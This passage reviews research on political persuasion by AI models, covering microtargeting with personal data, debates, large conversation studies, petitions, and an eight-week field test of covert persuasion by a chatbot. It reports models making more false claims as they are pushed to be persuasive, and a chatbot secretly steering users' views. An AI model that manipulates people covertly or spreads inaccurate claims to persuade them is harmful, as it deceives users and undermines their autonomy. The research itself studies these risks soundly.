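Errors in simulated opinion are harder to divide by source. Morris and colleagues report an error of 6.6 points. They found that the party, past vote and other attitudes estimated for their voter profiles missed the real totals by about 3.6 points on average, and they attribute the remaining 3 points to the language model. But independent errors partly cancel, so if these two were independent, the model's part would be √(6.6² − 3.6²), or about 5.5 points. Perfect profiles would then remove only about a sixth of the error, and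 better use of the profiles would matter much more.

Interviews for the poll run by Morris's newsletter had captured the Democrats' lead in 2026, so some of the missing information was knowable. An AI system given only the published averages could not have recovered that lead. One with access to the interviews could have found it, but would also have needed a reason to trust people's stated intentions over their voting records.

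## Experiments on AI persuasion with and without personal data

Campaigns can also use language models to change opinions, by having a model write to each voter or talk with them. The model's persuasiveness is separate from how much personal data increases it. An AI can be very persuasive and still gain nothing from personal data if the same arguments work best on nearly everyone. The same is true of messages that people write.

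### Single messages

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four policy issues. Some participants read a message tailored to one to nine of their own traits, such as age or party. Others read a message tailored to traits they didn't have, or one that GPT-4 wrote without personal data. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved support compared with a control group.

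| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The gap between 4.8 and 6.2 could be due to chance, but on China and NATO the untailored message was clearly better. Giving GPT-4 more traits didn't help either. Each extra trait changed the effect by an average of 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

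In the NATO results, whether personal data appeared to help depended on the comparison. Messages tailored to the reader beat messages tailored to the wrong traits by almost 5 points, but did nearly 3 points worse than messages written with no personal data. Because bad tailoring can do harm, the first comparison is weak evidence that personal data makes messages more persuasive.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4's picture of a group's beliefs may be wrong, or that it may write for a stereotype and put off the many group members who don't fit it. Simulated voters have the same weakness. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they agree with their critics that testing one model with one style of prompt can't show that personal data will never make AI more persuasive.

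Simchon and colleagues found a small gain from matching messages to personality, using the more generous comparison. ChatGPT rewrote each political advertisement in one version for people with high openness to experience and another for people with low openness, and participants rated the persuasiveness of a randomly chosen version from 1 to 5. Each standard deviation of mismatch between advertisement and reader lowered the rating by about 0.03, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the original advertisements, which people had written.

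Simchon and colleagues calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But they count people as persuaded if their rating is above the middle of the scale, whether or not they changed their mind.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports a similar comparison for political ideology. On one outcome, participants who were one standard deviation more liberal were willing to give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones. A campaign that knows a voter's ideology can therefore avoid sending the wrong message, but the comparison doesn't show whether matching messages to ideology works better than sending everyone the same good message.

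*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024, each with about 1,800 Americans. One was on immigration and the other on the teaching of controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background, a six-turn conversation that argued directly, or one that drew out the person's own doubts. Most of these moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

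The experiments could reliably detect differences of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, which is precise in absolute terms but around half the effect of a message. They should have detected a 70 percent gain, like the one Tappin and colleagues found for choosing among tested messages, but could easily have missed a 20 percent gain. The test of conversation also did not fully isolate the effect of conversation, because the model that argued directly had the participant's personal details and the generic message used none.

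### Debates with and without a profile

Much of the concern about AI and personal data comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 900 Americans debated a social or political question online for about 10 minutes. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the human and AI opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

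The headline finding is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64 percent of the time, leaving out cases in which the two were equally persuasive. The human in that comparison had no personal data, so the figure combines the two effects. Salvi and colleagues also report how each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants would agree more with the other side, compared with a human who had no data:

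| Opponent | Change in odds | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

An increase of 81 percent is a ratio of 1.81, and 1.81/(1 + 1.81) gives the 64 percent. The ratio for GPT-4 with personal data compared to GPT-4 without it is 1.81/1.22, or about 1.49, so the version with personal data would have been more persuasive about 60 percent of the time. The difference is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), with about 150 people debating each version.

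The debate format may also have made personal data unusually useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A profile can help a model choose the one argument it has space for, whereas a model that writes several paragraphs can include many arguments and let readers pick the ones they like. This fits the researchers' guess that personal data affected which issues GPT-4 raised, since its writing style hardly changed.

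Arguing an assigned side also tended to strengthen people's belief in it, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal data. The experiment may therefore have partly measured how well an opponent stopped participants from convincing themselves. Voters who talk to a campaign's chatbot don't normally begin by defending a position for four minutes.

### The largest test of personal data

A much larger experiment found a very small gain from personal data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about 9 minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

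The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They gave the model the participant's initial rating and reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included such details along with nine facts about the person, and used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. Averaged over the three methods, personal data added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

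Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.4 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
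| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal data made conversations less than 5 percent more effective. An experiment with a few hundred people per group could not have distinguished a gain this small from zero, which helps explain why the smaller studies disagree.

A conversation also gives the model personal information that no database contains. A participant who objects to a policy because of its cost will usually say so in the first reply, and the model can then address cost. Even the version given no data beforehand was therefore adapting to the participant, so a list of demographic traits had less to add. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding personal details to single messages didn't clearly make them more persuasive either.

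Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of checkable claims a model made explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, its accuracy fell from 78 percent to 62 percent.

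The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling one model to invent information slightly increased its inaccurate claims and made it no more persuasive. More likely, a model asked for many facts runs out of true ones and starts making false ones.

The effects also lasted to some degree. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

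### Candidates, policies and advertisements

Policy opinions may be easier to change than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking with an AI model changed people's candidate preferences in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Conversations of only three to five rounds changed preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

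Facts and policy arguments again worked better than arguments about a candidate's personality. In all three countries, models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia (2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiments show that open persuasion can work, but they don't show that voters would choose to take part in it.

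The comparison with advertisements used results from earlier experiments on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they showed some participants a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college tuition, while others discussed the subject with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

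An earlier experiment with an older model, run by a team that included all three researchers, had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion, but that result no longer holds for newer models. However, the chatbots also got far more of people's attention, with a typical conversation lasting seven turns and including more than 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign can't buy conversations of that length the way it can buy a 30-second slot in front of millions of people.

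Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to argue with facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In their second experiment, in November 2025, they reused the instruction from Hackenburg's team that told models to supply facts. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Across conversations, urging people to take a concrete step was strongly associated with persuasion, but using named sources and numbers had no clear association with it.

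The two teams' results may conflict partly because the teams measured different things. Hackenburg's team counted checkable claims, while Chen's had a model rate how prominently each conversation used evidence. It would be safest for a campaign to test each new model, because an instruction that improved the last one may make the next one worse.

### Models against skilled persuaders

Experiments with 2026 models give strong evidence that AI can be very persuasive in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of people. The models and the people all tried to change British participants' opinions on policy questions, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

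| Persuader | Effect in points | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average, and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

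The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and speed, about 55 words every minute and a half. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Much of the advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write, which requires no data about the other person.

These results supersede several earlier estimates. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran in 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 without personal data was not clearly more persuasive than an ordinary person. By 2026, AI was more than twice as persuasive as ordinary people. Argyle and colleagues' finding that conversation is no more persuasive than a single message also looks out of date, or specific to short exchanges with GPT-4. But a more persuasive model doesn't necessarily gain more from personal data. It may use a profile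 more skilfully, or its general arguments may be so good that a profile adds even less.

Most of the effect disappeared with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's advantage over humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. (Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had made things up.)

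### From opinions to actions

Campaigns also need their supporters to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could persuade British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

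Of the eight approaches in the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model combine the other seven approaches produced the most, at 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing. This is weak evidence that the two are independent, because there were only eight approaches and their effects on signing were so similar that random error could easily hide a modest relationship.

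Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who did. This suggests a better use for personal data than tailoring the argument to each person. A campaign with accurate support scores could have its chatbot try to persuade non-supporters and ask supporters to act. The chatbot would need only a rough idea of which side someone is on, which it could also learn by asking.

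But signing an online petition during a paid survey is much easier than voting weeks later. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect.

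### A field experiment in 2026

All these experiments paid people to discuss politics, whereas in everyday use people mostly talk to chatbots about other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

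After a month of normal use, the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions for some randomly chosen participants. For eight weeks in August and September 2026, it argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some participants who had used the unmodified chatbot had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

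| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations of opinion | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Share supporting $1,500 a month for everyone | 1 point | 21 points |

The 1-point change in the last row could be due to chance. The table also shows why effects from different studies are hard to compare. A move of 0.49 on a five-point scale is 12 percent of the scale's range, close to the effects of about 13 points that Hackenburg's team found on a 0 to 100 scale. But the same conversation changed the share of supporters by 21 points, because for many people a small change in rating was enough to change whether they counted as supporters.

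Covert persuasion was about a tenth as effective as the open conversation, and lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Adjusting for those participants doubles the effect to about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

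The remaining gap probably reflects shorter arguments and the passage of time. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect was also larger among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, although they may also have differed in other ways.

Velez and colleagues chose a favourable subject, basic income. Many people have no firm view on it, and economic problems come up more often than other political topics. After the first five weeks, they added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to everyone's home screen because the chatbot had had so few chances to bring up basic income. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

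Participants who used the covert chatbot were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it, each by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. In the experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

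### What a campaign could gain

The field experiment tested what a company could do with a chatbot that people already use, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. People who do bring up politics are also likely to be the most engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

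Suppose a campaign invites 100,000 people to chat about a ballot measure, and each conversation is as effective as the open conversation in the field experiment. The response rates in this example are invented.

| Situation | Conversations | Extra supporters at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent accept | 1,000 | 210 |
| 1 percent accept, and personal data makes the AI 5 percent more persuasive | 1,000 | 220 |
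| 2 percent accept | 2,000 | 420 |

Personal data adds 10 supporters, while doubling the response rate adds 210. Data could therefore be much more useful for finding people willing to talk than for deciding what to say to them. Support would also fade. If 40 percent of the effect remained after a month, 84 of the first 210 supporters would be left, and if 15 percent remained after most of a year, about 31 would be left.

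Paying people to take part would raise the response rate, but it is expensive. Salvi and colleagues paid about $3 per participant. At that price, a campaign with a 21-point effect would spend $15 per new supporter counted immediately afterward, or about $100 per lasting supporter if 15 percent of the effect lasts. Most voters don't sign up for paid surveys, so a campaign would have to pay more to recruit them. People may keep going once they start, though. Participants in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but they averaged seven.

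Voters may also object to campaigns that use AI this way. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about a political issue. It reports penalties both for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it.

Real campaigns also have opponents, but in most of these experiments nobody argued the other side afterwards. If two campaigns reach the same voters with equally good models, much of the effect should cancel out, as it does with other kinds of campaigning. To gain an advantage, a campaign would then have to reach more people or use a better model. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved support by 18.7 points, nearly 60 percent more than Grok 4's 11.8. That relative difference is more than ten times the relative gain from personal data in the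 largest test.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that control the best models could therefore influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But a campaign without access to those models could make up some of the difference. In the 2025 experiments, a small open-source model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose the best of the small model's possible replies.
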